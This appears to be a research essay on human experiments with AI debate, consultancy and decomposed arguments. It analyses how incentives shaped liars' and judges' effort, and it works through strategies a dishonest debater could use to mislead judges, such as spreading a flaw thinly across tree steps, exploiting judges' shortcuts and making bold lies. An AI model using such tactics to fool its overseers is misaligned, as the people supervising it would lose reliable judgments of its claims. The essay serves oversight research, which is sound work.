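Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 quoted from the story, which the judge couldn't read. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions and had to say how likely each answer was. The judge decided when to end the debate, which lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

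One debate concerned a Russian spy who sells weapons to some Cubans. The dishonest debater claimed the spy wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling them that his side favoured any disturbance close to the United States. At one point the judge gave this answer a probability of 70%. The honest debater then showed that the spy had stolen an invoice from the Cubans and planted it in a stolen car so that they would take the blame for his scheme. The judge ended the debate 99% sure of the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the judge chose the wrong answer.

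Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Dishonest debaters won the other 16% of debates, while dishonest consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, so the advantage of debate can't be due simply to judges seeing more of the text.

The consultancies also offer some evidence about how hard people tried. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time with no bonus, so they were clearly willing to mislead and fairly good at it. They also got help from regular feedback sessions, where the group discussed debates that had gone wrong and shared advice. A dishonest consultant who was asked for evidence on the other side could say that the story contained none, or could pretend to cooperate if the judge became suspicious. In debates, Michael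 and colleagues hid each speech until both sides had finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay could have revealed who was lying. The extra time may mean that lying was harder, but it also suggests that people didn't just write down the first lie they thought of.

Michael and colleagues still warned that there might be a dishonest strategy that defeats debate, but that their debaters either can't work it out or "give up too easily". They had no good way to check, because to find a missed opportunity to lie, a researcher has to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. An honest debater's mistakes are easier to find, because anyone who knows the story can point to a decisive passage that the debater overlooked. Michael and colleagues found such mistakes in 46% of the debates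 that judges got wrong.

This makes Michael and colleagues' error analysis somewhat lopsided. They suggest that judges could become more accurate as debaters become more skilled, because honest debaters will overlook less. They also expect dishonest debaters to improve, but the debates provide no comparable measure of how much.

### What a better lie was worth

A debater's score was log₂(*p*), where *p* was the probability the judge gave her answer at the end. The score was 0 if the judge was certain her answer was right, and it fell by one point each time the probability halved, to −1 at one half and −2 at one quarter. Judges lost a small amount for each extra round, but debaters didn't, because Michael and colleagues worried that a debater who expected to lose might argue badly to finish sooner.

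Suppose that Ruth is the dishonest debater and the judge gives her answer a probability of 0.2. She thinks that another hour with the story would turn up a quotation that raises this to 0.3. Her score would then increase from −2.32 to −1.74, a gain of

log₂(0.3) − log₂(0.2) = log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.585 points.

She would earn nothing beyond her hourly wage, and her position on the leaderboard would hardly change. The 19 people shared 154 debates, so each was the dishonest debater about eight times on average. An improvement of 0.585 points in one debate would therefore raise her average by about 0.07.

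The formula also affects which lies are worth telling. Suppose Ruth can either make a cautious argument, after which the judge will certainly give her answer a probability of 0.3, or tell a bold lie. The judge will give her answer a probability of 0.9 if the lie works and 0.02 if her opponent exposes it.

| Ruth's choice | Average score | Chance that the judge favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
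| Cautious argument | −1.74 | 0% |
| Bold lie that works 40% of the time | −3.45 | 40% |
| Bold lie that works 71% of the time | About −1.74 | 71% |

To do well on the leaderboard, Ruth should be cautious unless the lie has at least a 71% chance of working. But if she is always cautious, she loses every debate, and a researcher who looks only at judge accuracy will conclude that honesty won easily. If she were instead paid a flat $6 for each win, she would earn nothing by being cautious and an average of $2.40 by telling the lie that works 40% of the time, so she would lie.

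These probabilities are invented, but a debater caught lying really could lose that many points. The dishonest debater in the spy debate finished with a probability of 0.01 and so scored −6.64. Michael and colleagues also noticed that judges usually turned strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. A dishonest debater who took the leaderboard seriously therefore had good reason to avoid risky lies, even if some of them would have worked. A debater who ignored the leaderboard could take more risks but had less reason to prepare. Nobody seems to have tested whether the participants thought about the formula this way. A researcher who wanted to measure how often liars can win would do better to reward them for winning.

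### Whether the bonus explains the results

The two studies that paid liars a bonus found that arguments didn't help judges, while the study that relied on leaderboards found that debate worked well. This contrast might suggest, but does not show, that debate succeeds only when liars have nothing to gain.

| Study | Who argued | Reward for winning | What the judge could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
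| Barnes and colleagues, OpenAI, 2019–2020 | Researchers and contractors | None described | The debate, with no source text | Dishonest debaters exploited evasion, ambiguity and, apparently, obfuscated arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 14 freelance writers | 10 cents per judge for a right answer, 50 cents for a wrong one | One argument per side, quotations and 90 seconds with the story | No benefit from arguments |
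| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 10 or 12 freelance writers | 20 cents per judge for a right answer, 75 cents for a wrong one | Arguments, counter-arguments, quotations and up to 5 minutes with the story | No benefit from arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees, mostly competitive debaters | A place on a leaderboard | An open-ended debate with quotations, and answers to the judge's own questions | 84% accuracy in debate, 74% in consultancy |

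The OpenAI debates don't fit this explanation, because liars did well there without a bonus. Nor did the paid liars' arguments overwhelm the honest ones. If they had, judges who read both sides should have done much worse than judges who read neither, but in the two-turn study their accuracy was less than three percentage points lower, a difference that could easily have been chance.

The judges' access to the story is a more likely explanation. In the freelancers' experiments, judges with the story and some quotations were already right about three-quarters of the time, so the arguments could improve their accuracy only a little. Michael and colleagues' judges had no story to consult and depended on the debaters for information. In 91% of debates, they began within five percentage points of an even split between the two answers. Such a judge is easier for an honest debater to help, but also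 easier for a dishonest one to mislead, which may be why consultants could mislead judges so often.

The studies also used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to quotations, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposing experts are better than one expert who may be lying. Both sets of results could be correct if quotations supply most of the useful information and an opponent is valuable mainly because a lone consultant can hide the passages that matter. Michael and colleagues had no judges who saw only quotations, so they couldn't measure how much the debaters' own words contributed.

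Michael and colleagues pointed to the number of turns and the judge's freedom to ask questions as other possible explanations. A freelancer could write a misleading counter-argument knowing that nobody would reply to it. In an open-ended debate, the opponent might always get another turn, and a judge who noticed a gap could ask about it. Parrish and colleagues tested one extra turn and found no effect, but judges in that test could still consult the story and couldn't question the writers.

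Differences in skill make it harder still to isolate the effect of the bonus. The competitive debaters had years of practice at defending positions they hadn't chosen and received regular feedback. They may well have been more persuasive liars than the freelancers, despite earning nothing extra for it. They probably also had more reason to take their time, because they were paid by the hour while the freelancers received a fixed fee per story.

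The freelancers' bonuses could have contributed to the honest side's disappointing results. Writers earned 10 or 20 cents per judge for a convincing case for a right answer, a fifth to a little over a quarter of the rate for a wrong one. If they saved their effort for the answers they suspected were wrong, the honest arguments would have been less helpful than they could have been. Arguments for right answers got slightly higher quality ratings in both rounds, which is evidence against this explanation. But those ratings cover only four stories, and a decent argument takes less effort to write when the answer is right.

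No two of these studies differ only in what the liars earned, so we can't use them to determine how much a bonus matters. The NYU result is good evidence that judges can use debate to resist skilled and fairly willing liars when the facts are in a text that both debaters can quote. It is weaker evidence about someone prepared to spend days looking for a lie that works, and it doesn't settle what happens in subjects such as physics, where quotations can't decide the question. Michael and colleagues saw little sign of obfuscated arguments in their debates, but the stories being debated gave debaters less opportunity to construct them.

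### Human debaters since 2023

Researchers have since largely stopped using human debaters to test whether judges can find the truth. Language models do the arguing in the later debate experiments that Carro and colleagues review, and in their own experiment. In that experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy produced no improvement.

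People still argue in some related experiments. *This House Debates AI* (2026) compares a language model with human experts in Oxford-style debates, where two sides argue for and against a motion. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters. But raters chose winners by how well they debated, not by which side seemed correct, so we can't use these results to learn whether liars have a disadvantage.

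*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) extends the quiz experiment by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues with a second study, in which the model DeepSeek v3 tries to persuade quiz takers. The human persuaders' bonus depended on quiz takers choosing the assigned answer, right or wrong. This incentive is much closer to a dishonest debater's goal than a leaderboard based on log₂(*p*), but the persuaders again faced no opponent.

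Interest in human debaters continues. UK AISI cites the OpenAI debates as an example of human experiments that exposed flaws in a protocol. Irving, who wrote the original debate proposal with Christiano and Amodei, said in an online comment that he hopes for more debate experiments with human participants and for questions designed to reveal obfuscated arguments. He thinks the experiments since that proposal have been too weak in various ways to detect that problem. A larger experiment would help only if its dishonest debaters had enough time and motivation to learn to construct such arguments.

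## What judges stood to gain, and how carefully they judged

Ruth's lie can succeed because her opponent never found the quotation that exposes it, or because the judge skimmed past it. Judging takes effort too, since a judge has to read several speeches, compare quotations and think of questions. In some experiments, people did this dozens of times for the same wage whether they were right or wrong.

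### A score for honest probabilities

Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by average score. The score for each debate was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times he chose to continue for another round. The best possible score is 0, and nearly every real score is negative.

The first part is a proper scoring rule, which gives people the highest expected score when they report their true probabilities. Suppose Ruth's judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the inspector advised closing the bridge. The table shows his expected score for different reported probabilities, before any deduction for length.

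| Probability he reports | Score if the inspector did advise closure | Score if not | Average, given his real belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.76 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

He does best by telling the truth. This is true for any belief, as Michael and colleagues prove. A judge who believes *p* but reports *q* loses, on average,

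*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The deduction for length doesn't depend on *q*, so it gives him no reason to shade his report.

Simpler formulas often lack this property. If the score were just the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, a judge who was 80% sure would expect 0.68 from honestly reporting 80% and 0.80 from claiming to be certain.

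### When another round is worth its cost

Michael and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the judge's score for each extra round. They wanted to know what a judge could learn in limited time, and an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story. An honest judge should continue when he expects the next round to improve his score by more than the 0.05 penalty.

Suppose his probability is at 80% and Ruth's opponent has promised to produce the rest of the sentence. He thinks there is a 75% chance that the next round will raise his probability to 95%, and a 25% chance that the quotation will lower it to 35%. His expected score is −0.29 in the first case and −0.93 in the second, for a weighted average of −0.45. If he stops now, his expected score is −0.72. Another round would therefore improve his expected score by 0.27, which is more than the 0.05 penalty for the round, so he should continue.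 It would also raise his chance of choosing the right answer from 80% to 87.5%.

Now suppose the judge is already 95% confident and expects the next round to move him to 97% (with 80% probability) or 87% (with 20% probability). The round is worth about 0.02 and wouldn't change his verdict either way, so he should stop.

Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 by reasoning that a judge who is 90% confident would benefit from another round even if it made him only two percentage points more confident. The arithmetic is right, since his expected score would rise by about 0.07. But an honest judge can't count on becoming more confident, because if he could, he should be more confident already. A round is valuable because it might change his mind, and a judge who feels sure may underestimate that chance.

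The judges' hourly wage didn't depend on their score, so a better score only raised their place on the leaderboard. The wage paid them for reading another round, but not for reading it closely. Michael and colleagues later suspected that they had left out the time and effort of judging another round, which is Smith's decision cost. If a leaderboard point is worth a dollar to the judge, the round that might reveal the rest of the sentence is worth 22 cents to him after the deduction. If he would give up 50 cents to avoid reading two more speeches, he stops at 80%.

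### Signs of haste

Judges chose the wrong answer in about 24 of the 154 debates between people, and Michael and colleagues looked for the causes. In 38% of these errors, or about nine debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 8%, the judge had changed his mind and immediately ended the debate, so nobody could respond to his new reasoning. These groups may overlap because an error could have several causes.

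If the judges had caught all nine clear arguments and reached the right verdict each time, accuracy would have been about 90% instead of 84%. Michael and colleagues suggested making judges wait at least one more round after the first round or after changing their minds, or giving them a stronger incentive to be right.

This evidence is incomplete because Michael and colleagues looked for causes only in the debates that judges got wrong. If judges also stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got right, stopping early may have done no harm.

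The judges' probabilities suggest another kind of carelessness. When judges were at least 95% sure of an answer in these debates, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who says 99% in such cases scores −0.81 on average, while one who says 88% scores −0.53. That difference is larger than the deduction for five extra rounds. Judges did worse in consultancy, averaging −1.24, although they could have scored −1 by saying 50% at the start and stopping there. They were right 74% of the time, so a judge who always gave his preferred answer a probability of 74% would have averaged −0.83 before the deduction for length.

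A judge with more money at stake might have noticed this sooner. But a judge who feels 99% sure has no reason to report a different number, and the large bonuses that Enke and colleagues offered in Nairobi did little to correct errors that come from trusting a quick intuition.

### Four cents for ten percentage points

In their one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues paid the judges, who were online workers, 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for each correct answer. A judge who was right 65% of the time would earn an average of 41 cents a question, or $16.40 an hour at 90 seconds per question. Raising accuracy to 75% would add 4 cents a question, or $1.60 an hour.

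The reward for speed was much larger than the reward for accuracy. A worker who stays at 65% accuracy but takes 60 seconds per question instead of 90 earns $24.60 an hour, while one who uses the full 90 seconds to reach 75% earns $18. Parrish and colleagues kept the base pay low and the bonus high to discourage guessing, but with two possible answers, a guess is right half the time. Someone who guessed every 15 seconds would earn $84 an hour for as long as the questions lasted.

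Workers who guessed would soon have been barred. About one question in ten was a catch trial, which anyone making an honest attempt should have got right. In some of these, the argument for the wrong answer came from a different question. Parrish and colleagues barred workers who had seen at least five catch trials in one version of the task and got fewer than 60% right. Only 6.2% of workers were barred, and the typical worker got 89% right. The threat of losing the work was probably a stronger incentive than the bonus for a worker tempted to guess.

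It isn't clear that more care would have helped. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate, though slower workers may also have been weaker readers. Parrish and colleagues' pilot rounds, which set time limits of 60, 90 or 120 seconds, provide better evidence. The longer limits hardly improved the accuracy of judges who had the arguments to read. This looks like the flat part of Camerer and Hogarth's production function, where extra effort barely improves performance.

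The pay could still have affected the comparison the experiment was designed to make. Reading two arguments takes time, and the judge knows that one of them defends a wrong answer. A worker who skips both and skims the story loses little and reaches the next question sooner. If many workers did this, the experiment partly measured whether hurried people read arguments, as well as whether arguments help people who read them. But in the survey afterwards, workers who said they had used the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

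### Paying judges to admit doubt

In many real settings, a judge who isn't sure should say so. Parrish and colleagues let judges abstain in their two-turn experiment, and changed the bonuses partway through to make abstaining more attractive. Judges answered on a slider with three levels of confidence on each side.

| Judge's response | First bonus scheme | Second bonus scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 15 cents | 20 cents |
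| Slightly confident and right | 30 cents | 35 cents |
| Slightly confident and wrong | −5 cents | −17 cents |
| Fully confident and right | 60 cents | 45 cents |
| Fully confident and wrong | −60 cents | −55 cents |

Under the first scheme, a judge who is right with probability *p* expects 30*p* − 5(1 − *p*) cents from a slightly confident answer. This exceeds 15 cents when *p* is above 57%. Under the second scheme, the same calculation gives a threshold of 71%. Parrish and colleagues worked in steps of five percentage points, so they described the thresholds as 60% and 75%.

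The change raised the abstention rate from 7–8% to 20–26%, depending on what the judges had read. When judges answered, they were right 78–81% of the time under the first scheme and 82–83% under the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

If the judges had known which of their answers were doubtful, their accuracy on the questions they still answered should have risen more. Among judges who saw only the story and quotations, abstentions at the first judgment rose by 15 percentage points, while correct answers fell by 11.5 points and wrong ones by only 3.4. These judges therefore seem to have abstained mostly on questions they would have got right. Judges who had also read the arguments and counter-arguments did better, with right and wrong answers falling by about the same amount. Arguments might help people recognise when they are unsure, but the experiment was too small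 to show it.

Under the first scheme, judges abstained less often than the bonuses warranted. In a survey, several explained that they didn't like to appear indecisive, or thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. When Parrish and colleagues announced the new bonuses, they also told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. These instructions may have influenced judges as much as the extra 5 cents did, as Read would have expected.

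### Well-paid judges without a bonus

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models argue about stories from the same collection that the NYU researchers used. They paid their human judges $35 an hour throughout, regardless of accuracy. They selected their judges instead of offering a bonus. They trained 30 people for a week, tested them for another week, and kept 21 whose verdicts mostly agreed with the others' and who wrote good explanations. Judges had to explain every verdict in writing, which makes skimming harder.

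The judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, partly because judges at NYU had tended to stop too early. Inattention contributed to 25% of the errors in debates, compared with 38% at NYU. This is a modest sign of greater care, but the two research groups may have labelled errors differently. The most common problem, found in 67% of errors, was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which judges could not have fixed by reading more closely.

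Khan and colleagues also combined several judges' verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones. With up to six judges, accuracy in debates rose to between 95% and 98%. Carelessness may explain some of the individual errors, since if one tired judge misses a quotation, the others will probably catch it. But each judge read a separately generated debate, so combining verdicts also averaged out the honest debater's mistakes. Khan and colleagues left open which effect mattered more.

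*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 judges online, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued over factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 15 percentage points for judges with mainstream views and about 5 for sceptics, though the advantage for sceptics could have been due to chance.

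In describing compensation, Rahman and colleagues report a rate of about $16 an hour for the screening survey and mention no bonus for correct verdicts. To get careful work, they required judges to write at least 50 characters in each round and discarded sessions that people finished abnormally fast.

One of these precautions makes the comparison less fair. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had more careful judges, who had also had more practice. Judges were about equally accurate at the start of both sets of sessions, so the chosen judges didn't know much more about COVID-19. But a careful judge probably gets more out of three rounds of argument, which could account for some of debate's advantage.

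### Scoring rules that people misread

A score can motivate honest reports only if people understand it. During training, Khan and colleagues showed judges a quadratic score, a proper scoring rule that penalizes a report by the square of its distance from the truth. Many judges concluded that they should always claim to be as confident as possible. The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for accurate probabilities and paid them to spend an hour or two on a calibration game that teaches people to match their stated confidence to how often they are right.

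Judges would have lost little by overstating their confidence. Under a quadratic scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1, someone who is 80% sure expects a score of 0.84 from reporting 80% and 0.80 from claiming certainty. Harrison made the same criticism of auction experiments, where bidders lost little by bidding badly.

In the experiment that Gneezy cites, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, 2022) found that people can also err in the other direction. They studied the binarized scoring rule, which pays people in chances to win a prize so that their dislike of risk shouldn't affect their reports. The experimenters choose one of two urns at random, and a participant reports the probability *q* that it is red. She wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn is red and 1 − *q*² if it is blue.

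Suppose the experimenters tell her that the chance of red is 80%. She has an 84% chance of winning if she reports 80% and an 83% chance if she reports 70%, so the false report costs her about 8 cents on average. But if the urn is blue, the false report raises her chance of winning from 36% to 51%, and she may feel that this protection is worth the 8 cents.

Many participants who saw these figures moved their reports towards 50%. People who didn't see them reported the true probability more often, with no consistent bias. A third group learned the figures only through feedback after each round, and its reports became less truthful as it learned. A calculator that showed the overall chance of winning stopped the shift towards 50%, though many reports were still false. So the participants had understood the question about the urns but misreported because of the payoffs.

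The distortion can change what a study concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more overconfident than women. They found this difference only when participants didn't see the figures. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concluded that the most popular ways of paying people for their beliefs discourage truthful reports.

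Michael and colleagues gave their judges this sort of information in a graph showing the score they would receive if each answer turned out to be correct. In human debates, judges who reported less than 90% confidence tended to be right more often than their reported confidence implied. A pull towards the middle could explain this, but so could ordinary caution. Danz and colleagues could tell the difference because they had told participants the true probability, whereas nobody knows what a debate judge believes.

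This misreporting hardly affects judge accuracy, because a judge who says 70% when he means 80% still favours the same answer. It matters more to the debaters, because they see his probabilities after each round before deciding what to argue next, and his final probability determines their scores.

### Verdicts that count and verdicts that don't

Courts are the obvious place to look for judges with something at stake. Michael and colleagues compare debate with adversarial trials, and note that critics of the legal system think its judges sometimes reason towards the conclusion they want. Psychologists often study juries by giving a case to mock jurors, who know that their verdict will send nobody to prison. One way to test whether this knowledge matters is to give the same case to people who believe their verdict will count.

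In such a comparison, real consequences could change the conviction rate by making jurors study the evidence more closely or by changing how sure they want to be before they convict. Researchers couldn't tell from the rate alone which had happened. In the abstention experiment, the new bonuses and instructions had a large effect on when judges were willing to commit to an answer, and little or none on how well they judged. Parrish and colleagues could see this only because they knew the right answers, which researchers who use real criminal cases often don't.

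### Why a careless judge is different from a half-hearted liar

A half-hearted liar makes a protocol look better than it is, but a careless judge usually makes it look worse. Suppose that judges who pay attention are right with probability *A*, but that in a share *s* of debates the judge stops paying attention and guesses. Measured accuracy is then

(1 − *s*)*A* + *s*/2,

which is lower than *A* whenever attentive judges do better than chance. If judges at NYU guessed in 10% of all sessions, attentive judges would have been right in about 88% of debates and 77% of consultancies, instead of the 84% and 74% that Michael and colleagues measured. The gap between the protocols would have been 11 percentage points instead of 10.

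Weak incentives for judges do little to undermine findings that debate works. They cast more doubt on findings that it doesn't, such as those of Parrish and colleagues, because inattentive judges can hide a real benefit. Weak incentives for liars have the opposite effect, casting more doubt on findings that debate works.

This reasoning assumes that judges are equally careless under both protocols, but they may be more careless in consultancy because it takes more work. With no opponent to supply the rest of the sentence, the judge has to question Ruth to get it. Suppose judges are right 85% of the time under either protocol when they pay attention, but give up and guess in 5% of debates and 25% of consultancies. Their measured accuracy would then be 83% in debate and 76% in consultancy, and the whole gap would come from guessing.

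Judges often failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52% of the consultancy errors at NYU and 74% of those that Khan and colleagues examined. It is hard to say how much of this was due to lack of effort, but the NYU judges stayed for an average of 4.0 rounds in consultancies and 2.7 in debates, which doesn't suggest they gave up easily.

Instead of guessing, careless judges may follow a shortcut, such as choosing the answer with more quotations behind it. Parrish and colleagues' online workers tended to do this. If true answers are easier to support with quotations, the shortcut helps the honest side, so carelessness can make a protocol look better. But if Ruth works out the shortcut, she can exploit it by filling her speeches with irrelevant quotations. A judge who stops after one round helps her even more, because she can tell a bold lie without having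 to defend it.

Finally, Ruth stands in for an AI debater, and training selects AI debaters for winning, so a realistic experiment should make her want to win as much as possible. The judge stands in for the people who will supervise such systems, and they will get tired and bored too. If they are contractors on an hourly wage who read forty debates a week, an experiment with unusually careful judges would overestimate how well the protocol will work for them.

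## What participants stood to gain in the decomposition experiments

In a decomposition study, each judge sees only one small piece of Ruth's argument, so she can succeed without making the whole argument convincing, as long as no single piece looks bad. That takes patience, because she has to go over every piece, and researchers have seldom reported any reward for doing so.

### How Ought scored an argument in pieces

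The best documented of these experiments is the one on film reviews that Ought published in January 2020. One expert built a tree of subclaims and quotations, and a second expert attacked it. The reviews were by Roger Ebert, and one claim was that a film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert who wrote a claim had to be at least 90% sure either that it was true or that it was false. The second expert could rebut only with quotations from the review.

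In one step, judges rated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. In each other step, they rated a single subclaim, given the quotations for and against it. The average argument had about four steps, one for the main claim and three for subclaims.

At least four judges rated each step, and Ought combined their ratings using a chosen percentile and threshold. Suppose four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step passes if the threshold is 15% and fails if it is 50%. Ought classified a claim as true only if every step passed.

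### Settings chosen after the fact

Ought analysed 49 of these trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments, some of them on simpler versions of the same trees. With the full trees, the method accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, so 91% of the claims it accepted were true (precision) and it accepted 42% of the true claims (recall). It classified 69% of all claims correctly, compared with 51% for calling every claim false.

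The researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, looking for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Such a search can make poor judgments look reliable. In the simplest version of the task, judges saw the main claim with no evidence, and when they had to call each claim true or false, they were right about only 20 of 51. The same search still found settings with perfect precision for this version, because those settings accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

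Results for the full trees varied a good deal with the settings:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The best settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so a step failed if its most sceptical judge rated it clearly below 23%. The average tree received about 32 judgments, and one such rating was enough to reject a true claim. The method rejected 58% of true claims. That is the share it would reject if judges rated sound steps this low 2.7% of the time, so occasional haste or misreading could account for every true claim it missed.

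It can't explain how the false claims were rated, though. At the same rate of stray ratings, about ten of the 25 would have passed, but only one did. The judges noticed problems in many of them, and a more determined liar might have left fewer to find.

### Who wrote the false arguments

Ought employees wrote the claims and built the trees. They knew the experiment's purpose, which the researchers acknowledge may have biased them. The researchers mention no reward for a false claim that fooled the judges, and no payment to anyone else in the experiment.

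Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI also argued for false answers without a reported reward, but they were looking for lies that would defeat their rules. Ought's employees may have been just as curious about how their method could fail, or they may have hoped it would work. It is hard to know which motive they had, and the two would lead to very different trees.

Their job was easier than Ruth's in one way, because they could choose their own false claims, while she has to defend whichever answer is wrong. They also had instructions to choose claims that a small tree could support well.

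Ought warned that untrained experts might be worse at supporting false claims than true ones, and advised future experimenters to check for this. If they are worse, judges will reject false claims because they were argued badly, and the method will seem better at detecting falsehood than it is.

The ratings are consistent with this. Nine of the 25 false trees had a step that roughly a quarter of its judges rated below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true trees. A writer who badly wanted to win might have repaired those steps, though the review may have contained nothing better to quote.

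The researchers' analysis of errors doesn't settle this. Using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, they studied 12 true claims that failed and nine false ones that passed. Mistakes by the expert who built the tree were a substantial cause of eight of the 12 failures. A liar's mistakes would be found among the false claims that failed, but the researchers published no such analysis of those, since they counted as successes for the method.

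### Where a flaw can hide

The nine false claims that passed give some idea of what a better liar would do. In eight of them, the judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Eight also had steps too complicated for the judges to assess properly.

One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its heated reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they seem to prove the claim, but none of them connected the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the missing connection, because rebuttals had to be quotations and there was no text to quote.

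Another false claim was that the activists in a film were in high school. The review called them "kids" and "brats" to mean that they were immature adults. Clues to their real age, such as one character's college degree, were scattered through the text and hard to fit into a short rebuttal.

Ought proposed letting rebutters explain themselves in their own words, which should help with both problems. It also proposed telling the people who build trees to keep each step simple. This second remedy relies on the liar's cooperation, and a liar who earned money from the judges' mistakes would make the steps as complicated as the rules allowed.

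### The same lie in one step or in four

Suppose Ruth has to build a tree for the claim that the inspector did not advise closing the bridge. According to the report, the deck can carry normal traffic once the northern bearings are replaced.

If she doesn't much care, she might write a subclaim that the inspector thought the bridge fit for traffic as it stood, and support it with the first half of the sentence. The rebuttal quotes the second half, and the judges reject this step 80% of the time. Her other three steps are sound, and the judges reject a sound step 5% of the time. Her claim passes with probability 0.2 × 0.95³, or about 17%.

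If she is more careful, she can choose subclaims that are harder to refute. They might be that the deck is strong enough for normal traffic, that the bearings are due for replacement and that the inspector expects the bridge to keep carrying traffic. Each goes slightly beyond what the report says. The main claim then follows only if workers can replace the bearings while the bridge stays open, which nobody has said. If the judges reject each of the three subclaims and the final inference 15% of the time, her claim passes with a probability of 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

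| Argument | Chance that judges reject each step | Chance that the claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| True claim, argued honestly | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 81% |
| False claim, flaw in one step | 80%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 17% |
| False claim, flaw spread over four steps | 15%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 52% |

With equal numbers of true and false claims, the method would be right 82% of the time against the careless version of Ruth and 65% of the time against the careful one, with the same judges and scoring rule in both cases.

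Spreading the flaw would help Ruth less in a debate. Her opponent could tell the judge that replacing the bearings means closing the bridge, and a judge who read all four steps might notice that they all leaned the same way. With a tree, no judge sees enough to notice this. Ruth also doesn't need to hide a plainly false step among thousands, as in the obfuscated arguments that worried OpenAI's researchers.

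A liar who puts in little effort is also less likely to succeed. In a debate, Ruth might win despite one weak passage because her opponent attacked another. Under weakest-step scoring, she loses if the judges reject any step, so the outcome depends on her least careful one.

This affects how well a bonus would work. Suppose that judges would reject each of two bad steps in her first draft 80% of the time, while the other two steps are sound. Her claim has a 4% chance of passing. Repairing one bad step, so that judges reject it only 15% of the time, raises this to 15%. Repairing both raises it to 65%. At $6 for each claim that passes, the first repair is worth about 70 cents to her and the second about $3. If each repair takes effort she values at $1, she should make both. But if she considers them one at a time, she'll decide that the first isn't worth the effort and submit the draft as it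 is.

### Small doubts that add up

Letting the weakest step decide also ignores the way small doubts accumulate. If each of four steps is 85% likely to hold, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 52%. Each step would still easily pass a 50% threshold.

The more steps an unsound argument has, the more plausible each step can be. An argument with a 1% chance of being sound throughout could have four steps that are each 32% likely to hold, or twenty that are each 79% likely. Ought hoped to move on to deeper trees, which would let judges check claims about longer texts but would also give a liar more places to put a small distortion.

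Multiplying the ratings would catch this kind of lie, but it would also penalize long honest arguments. Twenty sound steps that judges rate at 95% each would have a product of only 36%. Requiring more confidence as the number of steps grows has the same drawback, so I don't see an easy way to solve this by changing the formula.

### Malicious experts in 2019

Ought had already assigned one participant to lie in the experiments that its *What we do and why* (2019) describes. An honest expert and a malicious expert each answered a question, such as what a critic thought of an album. The malicious expert gave a wrong answer, but neither expert could misquote the text. A judge then chose between the two answers and could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review.

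The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions. Both experts answered each one, and a different judge chose between their answers in the same way. This continued until a judge could decide without asking any questions.

Ought advertised for contractors at $25 an hour to play the judges and both kinds of expert. It wanted people who could work 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, because they would need time to become good at their roles. On top of any wage, the malicious experts received a reward for tricking the judge, which Stuhlmüller mentioned in the 2019 talk, while the honest experts received none. He didn't say whether it was money, points or a recorded win.

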